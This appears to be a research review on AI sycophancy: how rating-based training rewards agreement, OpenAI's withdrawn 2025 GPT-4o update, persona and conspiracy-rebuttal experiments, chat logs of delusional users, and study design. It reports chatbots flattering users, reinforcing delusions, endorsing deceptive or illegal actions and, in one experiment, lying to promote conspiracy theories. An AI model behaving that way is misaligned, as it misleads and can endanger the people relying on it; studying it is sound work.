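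Ratings would reward agreement even if nobody had confirmation bias. Suppose people's beliefs about a set of questions are right 80% of the time, and everyone honestly marks an answer as correct when it matches what they believe. They would then approve 80% of the answers from a model that is always right, and all of the answers from a model that always agrees with them. Like Prendergast's boss judging a report, the raters can judge an answer only by their own opinions.

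Sharma and colleagues tested whether people favour replies that match the user's views. They analysed 15,000 pairs of replies from a dataset that Anthropic had used for training, in which a crowd-worker had marked the more helpful reply in each pair. GPT-4 compared the two replies on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or closer to the user's views, and the researchers used a regression to estimate how much each feature affected the choice. Matching the user's views was consistently among the strongest predictors, though not always the strongest. Workers also tended to prefer the more truthful reply.

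No feature shifted the probability of winning by more than about six points, so matching the user's views would raise a reply's chances against an otherwise equal one from 50% to about 56% at most. Training can turn a small preference into a large one. Typically, a preference model learns to predict the raters' choices and gives each reply a score. Reinforcement learning then pushes the assistant towards high-scoring replies, with a penalty of strength β for moving away from its original behaviour. At its optimum, this training multiplies the original odds of one reply over another by e^(score difference / β).

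A 56% chance of winning corresponds to a score difference of ln(56/44), or 0.24. Suppose the assistant agreed half the time before training. With β = 1, it would agree 56% of the time afterwards, matching the raters' preference. With β = 0.1, the odds of agreeing would be about 11 to 1, so it would agree 92% of the time.

Real training also rewards other features, such as truthfulness, which can work against sycophancy. When Sharma and colleagues optimised replies to score well on the preference model for Claude 2, reinforcement learning made the assistant more likely to fit its feedback to the user's taste and to repeat the user's mistakes. But picking the highest-scoring of up to 32 candidate replies made it less likely to repeat mistakes or to fit its answers to the user's beliefs.

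"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" compared replies to 266 common misconceptions. A preference model scored a persuasive sycophantic reply above a bare correction 95% of the time. The sycophantic reply usually lost to a correction with an explanation, but it won 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions. Crowd-workers also usually preferred the explained correction, but less reliably on harder topics.

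Those crowd-workers did not hold the misconceptions, and they could not look anything up. Their mistakes show that a well-written falsehood can fool people who don't already believe it, but not that people reward answers for confirming their own beliefs. Someone who held the misconception would probably have chosen the sycophantic reply more often.

Sycophancy also has sources other than ratings. Claude 2 already showed some before reinforcement learning began. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, measured it in 13 versions of open models, saved at different stages of training. Base models, which have only learned to predict text, rarely dropped an answer when the user objected, but every version with further training did drop answers. That training starts with imitating example answers and only later uses preferences,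 so the examples may already teach a model to give way. When the objection named an alternative answer, most of these models gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because it was too agreeable. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company released the update on 24 and 25 April, changed the model's instructions late on the 27th to limit the damage, and began restoring the previous version on the 28th. As well as flattering people, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

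The update combined several changes, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. It adds that user feedback can favour agreeable answers, and that the chatbot's memory of a user sometimes made sycophancy worse.

Before its release, OpenAI's GPT‑4o update did well in the company's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update on the strength of the users' approval, a decision it later called "the wrong call". A few days before that admission, it had said in a shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give more weight to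 users' long-term satisfaction.

This is good evidence that users can approve of an update with a problem that becomes obvious within days of a wide release. It is weaker evidence that the ratings caused the problem, because OpenAI changed several things at once, described its explanation as an early assessment, and did not publish a comparison of the model with and without the new signal. The trial users may also have liked something else about the update, such as its more recent information. Neither statement includes evidence on whether anyone made worse decisions because of the update.

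### Four versions of one model

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested whether people approve of more sycophantic models by giving GPT-5.4-mini four personas. The default persona had no added instructions. The objective persona had to put accuracy above agreement and hold its position unless the user gave a good reason to change it. The mildly sycophantic persona had to affirm the user's view before gently raising any concern. The strongly sycophantic persona had to agree even when it had doubts, and never say the user was wrong.

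They first tested the personas with scripted users:

| Test | Objective | Default | Mildly sycophantic | Strongly sycophantic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers to neutral questions | 53.0% | 54.3% | 53.6% | 53.6% |
| Right answers after repeated pressure | 81.9% | 59.6% | 44.7% | 8.7% |
| Accepts the user's framing | 20.3% | 50.5% | 58.8% | 71.6% |
| Sides with whoever tells the story of a quarrel | 19.4% | 24.6% | 40.7% | 62.7% |

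The personas did about equally well on neutral questions, so the instructions changed how readily the model gave way rather than its knowledge. (The neutral questions were different from those in the pressure test, and harder.) The default was already quite sycophantic. It accepted the user's framing in half of its replies, and in three sets of opinion questions it agreed with the user 72% to 80% of the time, where 50% would be neutral.

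How sycophantic a persona appears depends heavily on the test script. When the user only asked "Are you sure?", the strongly sycophantic persona wrongly changed its answer on 15.4% of questions. When the user argued for an alternative answer over several turns, it ended up wrong on 91% of them, though it was presumably wrong on some from the start. When users said they liked a piece of work, the default praised it more than it otherwise would in 94.7% of comparisons, slightly more often than either sycophantic persona.

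In the first of two experiments with people, 200 Americans each talked with one of four personas about proposals for stronger content moderation on social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. On five-point scales, they rated the objective persona 0.7 to 0.8 points lower for respect than the other three, and about 0.5 to 0.6 points lower for satisfaction. They also trusted it about half a point less than the default. But they did not rate either sycophantic persona significantly higher than the default.

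The default's average ratings were already 4.4 out of 5 for satisfaction and 4.3 for trust, so people who liked extra sycophancy had little room to rate it higher. The objective persona may also have lost points for its tone. It was instructed to be respectful, but also to push back directly, skip unnecessary praise and stop once it had made its point, while the sycophantic personas had to be warm. Naveed and Fain acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of disagreement from that of tone. The students in Bo and colleagues' experiment rated a chatbot that corrected them about as highly as a sycophantic one, which suggests that tone matters a good deal.

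Participants in the experiment also did not have to choose between an accurate answer and a pleasing one. The accuracy scores come from factual questions with a scripted user, while the ratings come from policy discussions with no correct answer. People liked the most reliable persona least, but this does not show that they preferred false answers.

The personas made little difference to how often people changed their opinions:

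| Share of discussions | Objective | Default | Mildly sycophantic | Strongly sycophantic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion changed | 36.1% | 37.7% | 35.7% | 38.9% |
| Opinion moved away from neutral | 19.0% | 28.3% | 28.0% | 26.4% |
| Confidence fell | 13.9% | 3.6% | 7.0% | 9.7% |

The first row counts changes in either direction, so it could hide a difference in the kind of change people made. Subtracting the second row from the first leaves the discussions in which people moderated their opinion or switched sides without becoming more extreme. These made up 17.1% of discussions with the objective persona and 9.4% with the default. This pattern resembles Rathje and colleagues' finding that a challenging chatbot made political attitudes less extreme. However, with about 150 discussions per persona, chance could easily produce differences of this size.

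The odds of someone's confidence falling were about five times as high with the objective persona as with the default (95% interval 1.9 to 13.6). The evidence for a difference among all four personas is weaker (p = 0.056 after correcting for the number of outcomes tested). Average confidence rose by 0.38 points on a five-point scale, with no significant difference between personas. Since the questions had no right answers, these changes don't show whose confidence was better justified.

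In the second experiment, 198 other people each wrote two emails, one about receiving the wrong headphones and one about noisy neighbours. They wrote a first draft alone, got at least two rounds of feedback from their persona and revised the draft themselves. GPT-5.6 Sol then graded the drafts from 0 to 5 without being told which persona had helped.

Email scores rose by 0.34 points with the objective persona, 0.29 with the default, 0.32 with the mildly sycophantic persona and 0.24 with the strongly sycophantic one. After adjustment for the first drafts, the final scores did not differ significantly, and the confidence intervals rule out a difference from the default of more than about 0.2 points. People added an average of 14.7 words with the objective persona and 6.7 with the mildly sycophantic one, but the extra words did not noticeably improve the emails.

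Sycophancy had few chances to do harm in the writing task. All four personas had the same additional instructions, which invited them to point out problems with clarity, grammar and tone, so even the strongly sycophantic one had some freedom to criticise. The emails were also easy, and the writers had no mistaken belief for the chatbot to confirm.

### Advice about relationships

In a 2026 study in *Computers in Human Behavior*, Hall and Hart asked 438 participants to pick a romantic or relationship problem that was on their mind and discuss it with one of three chatbots. One validated the participant's thinking, one challenged it, and one was a popular model with its default behaviour. Lee (2026) describes the experiment in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (roughly, "It is people who choose the AI that agrees").

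People liked the validating chatbot more than the challenging one, enjoyed the conversation more and were keener to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging one felt they had learned more. They also wrote longer messages and explained their thinking in more depth, which Hall and Hart took as a sign of greater mental effort. The default chatbot's results were similar to the validating one's for liking, enjoyment and effort.

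Lee gives the direction of these differences but not their size. The measures also don't show whether the challenging chatbot helped. People can feel they have learned something when they haven't, and they may write at length either to defend a view or to reconsider it. If the man with chest pain answered a warning about his heart with three paragraphs on why it must be his stomach, he would score highly for effort.

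Several experiments suggest that people dislike being challenged more than they want extra agreement. Cheng and colleagues and Rathje and colleagues both found that people preferred approving chatbots to ones that blamed or challenged them. But Naveed and Fain's participants, and those in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment with 30 decisions, rated a default model no higher when it was made more sycophantic. If these results hold generally, ratings would push a blunt model towards the agreeableness of today's defaults, but not much further. The GPT-4o update may be an exception, since its trial users liked a model that was more sycophantic than the one it replaced.

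People also differ in ways these averages don't show. When a developer trains one model on everyone's ratings, users who would welcome objections, or who rate every answer for accuracy, still get a chatbot that other people's ratings have made more agreeable.

### Chat logs

Most of these experiments lasted minutes and used topics the researchers chose. Logs of real conversations can cover months, and they record what each side wrote and in what order.

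*Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports on an analysis of chat logs from 19 people who said that using a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. The chatbots frequently reinforced users' delusional and even dangerous beliefs. The logs are direct evidence that chatbots have done this in real use.

These logs cannot show how common this is, because the researchers selected people who had already come to harm. They also cannot show how much the agreement contributed, because there are no logs from similar people who were unharmed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of harmed users had a chatbot that usually agreed with them. Their logs would look the same whether the figure for unharmed users was 80% or 40%. At 80%, agreement would not distinguish the two groups, while at 40%, the odds of having had such a chatbot would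 be six times as high among harmed users.

Even a comparison group would not fully establish whether a chatbot's agreement harms users. Someone who is becoming delusional may send more extreme messages, and the chatbot may then agree with them. Such agreement would be more common in harmed users' logs even if it had no effect on those users.

Logs also reflect the models in use when they were recorded. Lee mentions a simulation at Georgia Tech in which a single instruction not to simply agree reduced the number of replies that supported delusions by 73.8%. If one instruction can change a model's behavior that much, a rate measured on last year's chatbots may be a poor estimate of this year's rate.

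Broader collections of chat logs include people whether or not they were harmed, but researchers have mostly used them to study other questions. Paruchuri and colleagues studied health conversations, and Jain and colleagues studied students' chats. Neither group both followed a real user from a mistaken belief through the chatbot's answer to a decision and compared that user with a similar one who got different advice.

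### Users' own reports

Noshin and Sultana (2026), in *The Illusion of Agreement with ChatGPT*, searched a Reddit forum about ChatGPT for 73 terms related to sycophancy. They collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments, written by about 54,000 users in the second half of 2025, and sorted the concerns they found into themes.

One user asked ChatGPT about a conflict with a colleague. The chatbot said the user's feelings were completely justified and the colleague had been disrespectful. The user later decided there had been no real conflict and that following the advice would have created one. Another user wanted help dismissing a colleague and got an email that cast the colleague as a villain, along with a rousing speech about leading everyone into a new future.

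Accounts like these show what people thought of the advice afterwards, which logs usually don't record. But they come from people who noticed the problem. Someone who was misled by a chatbot still believes its advice was good and has no reason to complain, so the worst failures may be the least likely to appear. These accounts may also overstate the problem, since a forum where people swap stories about sycophancy may attract unusual cases and encourage readers to see it in their own chats.

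Many reports are also second-hand. One user described a relative's former partner as delusional and was "nearly certain", but did not know, that he was taking legal advice from a chatbot. Other users complained of the reverse of sycophancy, saying that ChatGPT had refused to admit mistakes or had told them they had misunderstood it.

Noshin and Sultana estimate that about 2.6% of the posts and comments found by a search for sycophancy concerned delusions and 1.4% concerned addiction. They found these shares by matching words, and they warn that the figures do not measure true prevalence. The figures also cannot be used to estimate the risk to ChatGPT's users, because they are shares of posts and comments rather than of users, and one dramatic story can attract hundreds of comments.

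### Delusional beliefs after long chats

The most serious records concern people who became delusional during intensive chatbot use. Au Yeung and colleagues describe a typical course in which someone begins with ordinary tasks, then drifts towards unusual ideas, which the chatbot affirms and elaborates. Three themes recur: a spiritual awakening or mission, a belief that the AI is conscious or godlike, and a romantic attachment that the person thinks the AI returns. Delusions are much more common in these reports than hallucinations or disordered speech, which is one reason some researchers prefer "AI-associated delusions" to the popular label "AI psychosis".

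A detailed case can establish that a belief grew while a chatbot was supporting it. It can also suggest how, if the transcript shows the person adopting ideas the chatbot introduced. It cannot show that the person would have stayed well without the chatbot. Mania, for example, can make people sleep less and talk more, so long nights of chatting may be an early symptom as well as a cause. The belief may also have been fixed already, and the person may have turned to the chatbot because friends had stopped listening.

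Most known cases reached researchers through journalists or individual doctors, who tend to report the striking ones. An ordinary psychotic episode in which the patient happened to use a chatbot may go unreported, and a mild case may never reach a doctor. Au Yeung and colleagues based their list of typical features on such reports and their own clinical judgment, and they say nobody has yet established how often each feature occurs.

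OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.07% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. This is the best-known estimate of how common such signs are, but Au Yeung and colleagues point out that nobody outside the company has validated it, and that it does not distinguish delusions associated with AI from other psychosis.

The figure also has to be compared with how common psychosis already is. Schizophrenia alone affects roughly 0.3% of adults and adolescents in some populations and a similar share of people worldwide, so hundreds of millions of users will include many people with psychosis even if chatbots never cause it. The 560,000 could include thousands of new cases caused by chatbots, or none. To find out, researchers would need to know whether people who start using a chatbot heavily then fall ill more often than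 similar people who don't.

The cases provide even less evidence of how the two biases combine. A delusion by definition resists contrary evidence, so the uptake rate was probably very low by the end. But if the chatbot raised few objections before then, there is no way to tell from the record whether the person would have listened to one while the idea was still only a suspicion.

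## Which disconfirming information gets through

Chat logs can't show whether a deluded user would have listened to an early objection. Experiments can, and the answer depends on the kind of objection. A chatbot could offer the man with chest pain at least six kinds:

| Kind | Example | Does a sycophantic model offer it? | Do readers use it? | Evidence on the two together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrary verdict | "This is probably not reflux." | Often not | Often if the belief is new, less if it is established | Inference across studies, plus one small direct experiment |
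| Specific factual rebuttal | "Antacids usually ease reflux, and yours haven't." | Unknown, except under instruction | Yes, even many firm believers | Inference across studies |
| New argument | "Smoking makes heart disease more likely." | Sometimes (15% to 27% of opposing arguments) | Apparently | Direct, but with uptake inferred |
| Unselected sample of cases | What the last 20 patients with this pain turned out to have | Rarely | Yes, in a number puzzle | Direct, for the end result only |
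| Statement of uncertainty | "I can't tell whether this is your heart." | Unknown | Unknown | None |
| Mild objection after praise | "Good thinking! You could mention it to a doctor." | Probably often | Weakly | Inference across studies |

Evidence counts as direct here if it comes from an experiment in which real people responded to a live model and which varied how freely the model raised objections. No experiment seems to have reported both a raise rate and an uptake rate for any of the six.

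### Verdicts and the facts behind them

Models often don't tell users they are wrong, even when most people would. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* reports that the models Cheng and colleagues tested endorsed 47% of a set of deceptive, immoral or illegal actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

When an AI does give a verdict that contradicts people's own view, they often follow it if they have only just formed that view. In a study by Röthlingshöfer and colleagues, participants changed their diagnosis in almost half of the trials where the AI contradicted them. But that AI also gave reasons, and participants had held each diagnosis for no more than a few minutes.

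Many psychologists had argued that conspiracy beliefs meet emotional and social needs, so facts should barely affect them. Costello, Pennycook and Rand tested this in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024). They had GPT-4 Turbo talk with 2,190 people about a conspiracy theory each person already believed and respond to the specific evidence that person gave. Belief fell by about 20%, and the effect was still there two months later.

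In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) then removed parts of the treatment one at a time. Participants named a theory they believed, explained why, and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The first experiment had 1,290 participants and the second had 903.

| Experiment | What the AI did | Fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Full rebuttal | 10.9 |
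| 1 | Informed people without trying to persuade them | 11.6 |
| 1 | Gave replies half as long | 13.8 |
| 1 | Rebutted the theory in what participants were told was a debate | 11.9 |
| 1 | Rebutted the theory after a notice that it would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| 1 | Tried to persuade without facts or reasoned arguments | 3.8 |
| 2 | Full rebuttal | 14.6 |
| 2 | Sent one tailored message, with no dialogue | 11.8 |
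| 2 | Discussed an unrelated topic | 1.4 |

The version without facts still told people that their theory was false, so it comes close to a bare verdict. It reduced belief by about a third as much as the full rebuttal. This comparison doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of facts, because the model used stories and appeals to empathy instead. The first experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least six or seven points, so the features that seemed not to matter may have had smaller effects.

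Facts get through, but readers may still discount them heavily. Full rebuttals in the first experiment contained about 26 factual claims each and lowered average belief from 80.5 to 69.6. If those averages were one person's belief, the odds on the theory would have fallen from 4.1 to 2.3, so the whole conversation would have counted only as much as one observation that was 1.8 times as probable if the theory was false as if it was true. Some of that caution may be reasonable, since people can't easily check what a chatbot tells them. In pooled data from three experiments, effects were larger among people who trusted AI more, though people with low trust also changed their beliefs substantially.

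Beliefs that matter to someone's identity might be harder to shift. In Nautilus, the researcher Oktar warns against expecting much from information alone when a belief ties someone to family, religion or a political group. In the second experiment, the full rebuttal lowered belief more than the unrelated chat did, by 9.8 points among people who called their theory very important and by 14.7 points among the others. The difference between the two groups could be due to chance (p = 0.11). The most committed believers may also be missing from online studies like these.

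Two follow-ups tested how far the result extends. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) ran the dialogue with 955 people and found similar reductions when participants thought they were talking to a human expert. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* tested the dialogue on theories about the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump, within days of the event. The dialogue reduced belief by 0.38 standard deviations compared with an irrelevant chat or a fixed fact sheet. The 2024 study had found effects of 0.79 and 1.15, so rebuttals may work less well while few facts are known.

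All these experiments used a model instructed to rebut the belief, so they measure how readers respond when the raise rate is close to 100%. A sycophantic model might instead offer facts that support the belief. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested the effect of arguing for a theory. They recruited people who were unsure about a theory and told standard GPT-4o to argue either for or against it, allowing it to lie. Belief rose by 11.9 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.9 when it argued against. Participants rated the model arguing for the theory higher on new information and argument quality, and rated the two about equally unbiased.

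When the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, the rise in belief shrank from 11.9 to 4.6 points, while rebuttals remained about as effective. This result is more encouraging than the simulations of a bot that selects true facts to agree with its user. But a fact-check rated 91% of these theories false, so the model probably had few true facts to support them. The instruction might help less with the many everyday questions that have plenty of true facts on both sides.

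Bo and colleagues ran the only direct experiment on contrary verdicts. Their students used both a sycophantic chatbot and one that tended to correct them, and more of the students' beliefs moved from wrong to neutral or correct with the correcting chatbot (p = 0.005). The test treats 576 before-and-after ratings from only 24 students as independent, so the evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests.

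### Arguments the reader has not considered

Conlon and Schwardmann provide the best measurement of what a model leaves out. Their default chatbot raised about a quarter of the opposing arguments and still moderated people's decisions, perhaps because those arguments were more often new to them.

The conspiracy experiments give two reasons to doubt that novelty always helps an objection. In *Just the Facts*, people who said they had heard many counterarguments before changed their beliefs about as much as everyone else. The measure of prior exposure was crude, and someone who has heard general objections may never have heard a reply to their own evidence. But people who had found earlier counterarguments weak changed less, which suggests that quality matters as well as novelty.

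The other reason is that supporting arguments can be new too. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues first ran their comparison on a version of GPT-4o without safeguards. On a ten-point scale for information new to them, participants rated the model 6.2 when it supported the theory and 5.1 when it opposed it. A sycophantic model might therefore tell users more that is new to them than a model that disagrees would, when they suspect something but know few arguments for it. The man with chest pain knows that reflux burns, but he may not know that stress and coffee are often blamed for it.

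### Unselected cases and broader answers

A model that picks examples to fit the user's guess won't offer a random sample. Batista and Griffiths found that random examples helped people discover the number rule far more often than the default chatbot did. In the medical case, the model would tell the man what a random sample of patients with his symptoms turned out to have, without selecting those with reflux.

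Leung and Urminsky tried something similar by broadening the answers people received. They had already shown that people who searched Google with opposite terms came away with different beliefs. To check that the terms were not responsible, they showed 251 people the same page of results on caffeine but varied the search term they said had produced it. Beliefs no longer differed, so the earlier difference had come from the results.

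In the paper's last experiment, 793 people wrote a question about how age affects mental ability. One chatbot gave a narrow answer, the most relevant one, and the other gave a broad answer that covered several perspectives in the same number of words. On a scale where higher numbers meant a more positive view of ageing, beliefs averaged 3.98 after the broad answer and 3.40 after the narrow one. People rated the two answers as equally useful and relevant.

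The broader answer made a difference, so readers took in some information that didn't suit them, at least on a topic where few people said they were looking for confirmation. But the averages don't show whether the people who changed were the ones who had been wrong.

A broad answer also differs from an unselected sample, which would show each diagnosis in proportion to how often it occurs. If 19 of the last 20 patients with the man's symptoms had angina, an answer that gave equal space to reflux would mislead him.

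### Uncertainty and softened objections

No experiment in this literature has tested whether a sycophantic model admits uncertainty and whether users become less sure when it does. The nearest evidence is a betting experiment by Kappes and colleagues, in which people largely ignored how certain a partner was when the partner disagreed with them. That partner always gave an answer, so the experiment is weak evidence of how people respond to an adviser who admits not knowing.

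Uncertainty might even protect a false belief. Oktar gives the example of people who think the climate is too complex to study, and so disregard what scientists have found. The man might likewise take "I can't be sure" as permission to keep believing it is reflux.

An admission of uncertainty could do more if a question followed it. In *LLM-as-an-Investigator*, Marozzo and Liò (2026) built an assistant for diagnosing technical faults. It repeatedly looks for a finding that would weaken the leading explanation, then asks the user about it. If a water pump sometimes fails to start, the assistant might ask whether the motor hums or stays silent. If a chatbot asked the man whether the pain came on when he climbed stairs, he might mention a fact he had left out of his question. Marozzo and Liò tested their assistant on cases from 303 forum threads with a simulated user, so the test can't show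 whether a real person would accept what the answer implied.

There is a little more evidence on mild objections. The slanted ChatGPT answers in Leung and Urminsky's study included a caveat beginning "However", but the two groups' beliefs still ended up about half a standard deviation apart. With Google results, the gap was 0.54 standard deviations on gas prices, 0.29 on crime and 1.39 on nuclear energy. The caveat might have narrowed the gap on nuclear energy, but there is no sign that it did on gas prices or crime. No group saw the same answers without the caveat. The answers also agreed with the query without praising anyone.

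Naveed and Fain's mildly sycophantic persona comes closer, since it had to affirm the user's view before gently raising any concern. People moderated their opinion or switched sides in 7.7% of discussions with it and 17.1% of those with the objective persona. The samples were small, and nobody counted how many concerns each persona raised.

The praise may do little harm. In *Just the Facts*, the version instructed only to inform people used much less rapport-building than the full rebuttal but reduced belief by about as much. Rathje and colleagues also traced more extreme attitudes to one-sided facts, not to validation. So "You could mention it to a doctor" is probably weak because it gives the man no reason to go. An experiment could test this by giving people specific and vague versions of the same objection, each with and without praise before it.

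### Whether more disagreement is always better

*Generative Echo Chamber?* (Sharma, Liao and Xiao, 2024) tested whether a chatbot that always objects could make up for the objections that sycophancy may hide. The study used GPT-4 and topics such as universal health care. Participants asked a search system at least three questions, then wrote a short essay. The system favoured their side, opposed it or stayed neutral. The researchers measured slant as the percentage of queries or sentences that fitted a person's original view minus the percentage that went against it.

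| | Agreeing system | Neutral system | Opposing system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slant of queries | 42.9 | 15.6 | 12.3 |
| Slant of essay | 51.7 | 34.8 | 15.6 |
| Shift towards original view (six-point scale) | +0.27 | 0.00 | +0.08 |

The agreeing system nearly tripled the slant of people's questions. One user replied "Yeah, give me that information please" and asked for the arguments in favour. The increase supports one link in the feedback loop, in which an agreeable answer leads to a more slanted next question. Tests with single messages could not examine this link.

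The opposing system barely changed what people asked, and although their essays became more balanced, their opinions did not move. They evidently took in the objections well enough to write them down, so an uptake rate would be high if based on essays and close to zero if based on changes of opinion. In the same study, people spent an average of 117 seconds reading answers that agreed with them and 79 seconds reading answers that disagreed. This fits biased reading, but reading times varied greatly and the comparison did not adjust for answer length.

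A chatbot that argued back did change opinions in a smaller experiment, *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026). Its 83 participants prepared with a chatbot before discussing a social issue with another person. Opinions changed for 59% of those whose chatbot always opposed them, compared with 31% for a balanced chatbot and 33% for a reinforcing one. With about 28 people per group, the true difference between the opposing and balanced chatbots could be anywhere from a few percentage points to about 50. People trusted the opposing chatbot less, and the study doesn't show whether the changes were improvements.

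Whether constant opposition helps depends on how many people start out wrong. Suppose again that 70 of 100 people are right at first on a question with two options, and that 45.7% of those contradicted switch. An adviser that contradicts everyone corrects 14 of the 30 who were wrong but misleads 32 of the 70 who were right. That leaves 52 right, compared with 72 after the sycophantic adviser in the earlier example. If everyone is equally likely to switch, contradicting them all helps only when more than half start out wrong. Nearly all conspiracy believers start out wrong, so success with them doesn't justify a chatbot that argues with everybody.

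In *Confirmation bias: A challenge for scalable oversight* (2025), readers who saw arguments were more accurate than readers without them when a language model's guess was wrong, but not overall. Batista and Griffiths found that random examples helped more people than examples chosen to contradict their guesses. Ibrahim and colleagues compared sycophantic AI mainly with a neutral version because an AI that actively challenges people may have effects of its own.

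A devil's advocate may be more useful in a group, where it can support someone who already disagrees. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) describes a junior team member who felt less isolated because "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion". Another questioned whether the AI was worth the mental effort if the decision came out the same. The paper hypothesizes that moderate challenge improves decisions while too much overloads the group.

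How a chatbot disagrees also matters. Song and colleagues cite an experiment by Tanprasert and colleagues in which a persuasive debating chatbot encouraged reflection, while a quarrelsome one led people to strengthen their own counterarguments. In *Just the Facts*, calling the conversation a debate did not noticeably weaken the rebuttal's effect, so open disagreement alone is not enough to make people stop listening.

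### Whether a warning is enough

Users may need some warning that a system is agreeing with them, because they don't readily notice it. In Sharma, Liao and Xiao's experiment, people recognised that the opposing system was biased against them but did not rate the agreeing system as significantly more biased than the neutral one.

*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested three labels on 2,610 people. The first said only that they were talking to an AI, the second warned of sycophancy, and the third also described its effects on relationships and well-being. The first label had no detectable effect on any measure. Warnings about sycophancy changed how people saw the chatbot and reduced their dependence on it, but the chatbot still influenced them just as much.

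This seems to conflict with the simulations by Chandra and colleagues, in which users who knew about sycophancy rarely became sure of something false. But those users could work out how much to discount each answer, and a label doesn't include that information. A label also can't supply the missing facts, so even a man who ignored the chatbot's agreement completely would be 75% sure that he had reflux.

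Asking users to correct for their own bias has helped a little. Before some people searched, Leung and Urminsky asked them how their beliefs might have differed with the opposite search term. This cut the gap between people assigned to search for caffeine's benefits and people assigned to search for its risks from 1.67 to 0.87 points. In a separate experiment with 130 people, a second search did not weaken the link between their earlier and later beliefs. Koyuturk and colleagues' training stopped the model from copying some errors exactly, but did not significantly improve final rankings.

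The conspiracy experiments suggest that warnings can also fail to reduce beneficial influence. Telling people that the AI would try to change their minds did not make its rebuttal detectably less persuasive.

A warning may work better when it comes with specific corrections. After the version of GPT-4o without safeguards had argued for a theory, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues told participants that it had misled them and used a second AI to rebut each false claim. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. No group received only the warning or only the rebuttals, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

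## How to evaluate the person and the model together

Tracking objections through both the model and the reader costs far more than testing the model alone. It is worth the money only if the model's own scores are a poor guide to how well people do with its help, and the evidence suggests that they are.

### Why a model's own scores are not enough

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios. Participants named the conditions that might be responsible and chose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some consulted GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge.

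When the models received the full scenarios, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. In conversations with participants, they mentioned one in 66% to 73% of cases, and fewer than 34.5% of the participants' final answers included one. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as those of people with a chatbot. People with a chatbot also did no better than the control group at choosing a course of action.

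Information was lost at two points. The researchers read 30 conversations closely and found that 16 began with a message that gave only part of what the model needed. Participants then left out relevant conditions that the model had mentioned. Confirmation bias need not be the cause of this apparently low uptake. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34.0% of these were relevant. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7% were relevant, so participants chose little better than random picks from the suggestions. The researchers also did not record what participants suspected before the conversation.

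The models' exam scores were no better at predicting how their users would do. Models sometimes scored above 80% on licensing-exam questions about conditions for which their users scored below 20%. The models date from 2024, and newer ones would probably do better alone, but we can't infer from that how much better their users would do.

You also can't predict from a model's accuracy alone how accurate people will be when they use it. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes a study in which an AI was 73% accurate on each of two tasks. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people were 55% accurate alone and 69% with the AI, slightly worse than the AI alone. At classifying images of birds, they were 81% accurate alone and 90% with the AI, far better than the AI alone.

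### What simulated users can replace

Having a language model play the user costs less. Bean and colleagues simulated 300 conversations this way. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real participants. Their choices were also too uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, they chose the right course of action either every time or never. They also named relevant conditions most often in different scenarios than people did.

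Simulated users are still useful for testing the model alone. Researchers can use them to state the same belief in a hundred ways, find which objections a model tends to omit, and get a rough raise rate for planning the experiment with people. Real participants' opening messages are better than invented ones because they reflect what people actually leave out. Researchers can send these messages to each new model and score its first reply, but they can't reuse the later messages, because participants wrote those in response to a different model.

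A simulation can't measure the uptake rate, the correction rate or a person's confidence. A model told to act stubborn only reflects its instructions and training, so its stubbornness can't be used to estimate a real person's.

### The design

Before receiving advice, each participant should answer a question that has a known answer and estimate how likely they are to be right. As Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) explain in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, when someone ends up agreeing with correct advice, only this first answer shows whether the advice persuaded them or they already thought so. Stating an answer may make people reluctant to change it, so a small group should skip this step. If that group's final answers differ from the others', giving a first answer had an effect.

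The sample needs enough people who start with the right answer and enough who start with a wrong one. Researchers can choose questions that about half of people get wrong in a trial run. Assigning the starting view at random is a stronger method. In the chest pain case, some participants could first read a fact that suggests reflux, and others a fact that suggests angina. Those who start wrong would then be as able, on average, as those who start right.

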